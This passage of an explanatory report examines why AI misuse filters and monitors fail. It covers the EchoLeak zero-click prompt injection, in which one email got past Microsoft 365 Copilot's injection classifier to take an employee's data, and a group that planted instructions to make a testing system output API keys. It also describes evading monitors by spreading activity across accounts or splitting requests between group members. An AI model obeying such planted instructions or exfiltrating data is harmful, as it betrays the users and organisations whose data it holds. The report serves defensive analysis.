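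Under this arrangement, Help Net Security points out, customers now have to staff the queue of alerts. If serious misuse is rare, most of those alerts will probably be false alarms, and a small firm may have nobody qualified to judge them. Anthropic has also not disclosed the length of the rolling window, which matters because an attacker could spread activity over a longer period.

Separate storage could also hide a pattern that spans several customers. If a criminal uses keys from ten customers, each customer's records contain only a tenth of the activity. OpenAI's announcement mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts, but neither company has explained whether its software can combine evidence from different customers' storage.

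### An outsider's email and an employee's assistant

Inside a company, a filter's users also share documents and messages, some of which outsiders wrote. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. The vulnerability let an outsider with no account at the company obtain an employee's data by sending a single email, and the employee did not have to click on anything.

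The email could get past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections. Copilot's permission rules did not help either. They limited Copilot to data the employee was allowed to see, but the instructions came from someone who had no right to any of it. A classifier that examines wording cannot reliably detect that an email's author lacks the reader's authority.

In a post on EchoLeak, Willison (2025) repeats his earlier point that data theft becomes possible whenever a system combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. An operator can use ordinary software to restrict how the system sends information out, whatever the email contains.

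The security group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May. Customers did not have to act, but every affected organisation remained exposed for about four months before the repair. Private disclosure presumably limited the danger during that time.

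Field Effect found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak in a real attack. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because victims who never had to click anything would have little reason to suspect an attack.

Anthropic describes a criminal group that used prompt injection to steal an AI company's API keys for several providers' models. The group planted instructions in material processed by the company's automated testing system, which then output the keys. The group tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic does not report whether the first victim had an injection filter, so the case is clearer evidence of the danger of giving such a system valuable keys than of a filter failing.

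### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can also try to make a filter block somebody else's legitimate work. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates this in laboratory experiments on public datasets rather than reporting a real incident. The attacks either interfere with the text that accompanies a user's requests or corrupt a safeguard's training. The study's defence against the first method is to inspect the user's software and configuration files and remove whatever the attacker added. A provider can make this easier by showing which part of the input caused a block, since the user may never have seen that text. Developers can also test for false alarms under attack as carefully as they test for misses.

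### Several people in one conversation

None of these incidents took place in a conversation that several people knowingly shared. The most direct evidence about such conversations is still the laboratory work by Yang, Zhu and colleagues. They tested models, not filters, so their results are little help in estimating how well a filter would perform in a group.

In the closest incident, strangers shared an account but not a conversation. In September 2026, Anthropic described an account that a reseller used to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for dual-use virus research in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the proposed work focused on making a virus less dangerous.

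Anthropic concluded that providers also need information about accounts and institutions, but in this case the account's history was misleading too. A monitor that kept one record per account would have combined suspicious messages from a dozen people, and a ban would have affected all of them.

The same problem arises in group chats, where the sharing is open. Suppose one colleague asks a shared assistant about a dangerous chemical, and another then asks it to summarize the discussion. A filter that checks the whole transcript may block the summary because of the first person's question. Checking each person's messages separately avoids this, but it lets two people split a forbidden request between them. The filter could also apply the strictest member's settings to everyone, as ChatGPT's group chats did for minors, but then one new member can restrict a conversation that others started.

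Larger groups also trigger more false alarms. If twenty people each send 20 messages, and the filter has an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly flagging each message, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%, compared with 1% for one person alone. Whether a false alarm interrupts one member or all twenty depends on how the operator set up the filter's response.

To judge whose message counts, a filter needs at least a reliable record of who wrote each message and what each person is allowed to do. Existing interfaces usually merge everyone's messages into one transcript, which isn't reliable because anyone in the conversation could imitate another member's name in the text.

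### How common are these failures?

One well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible. EchoLeak proved that an email could get past an injection filter in a widely used product, even if no criminal ever sent such an email. To estimate how often these failures happen, researchers would also need to know how much the products are used and how many failures went undetected.

Published cases are a poor sample for this purpose. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, and states that they "aren't typical misuse". They also include only attackers it caught. If Anthropic finds distillation mainly through shared payment methods and internet addresses, its reports will omit campaigns without such links. An increase from one report to the next may mean more attacks, better detection or more willingness to publish.

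Anthropic also reports one systematic search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. The search found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but it could include only activity the company had already linked to those institutions.

A provider could instead have people review a random sample of all its traffic. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful exchanges. Reviewers who read the sampled exchanges one at a time would also miss most distributed campaigns, for the same reason the filter did.
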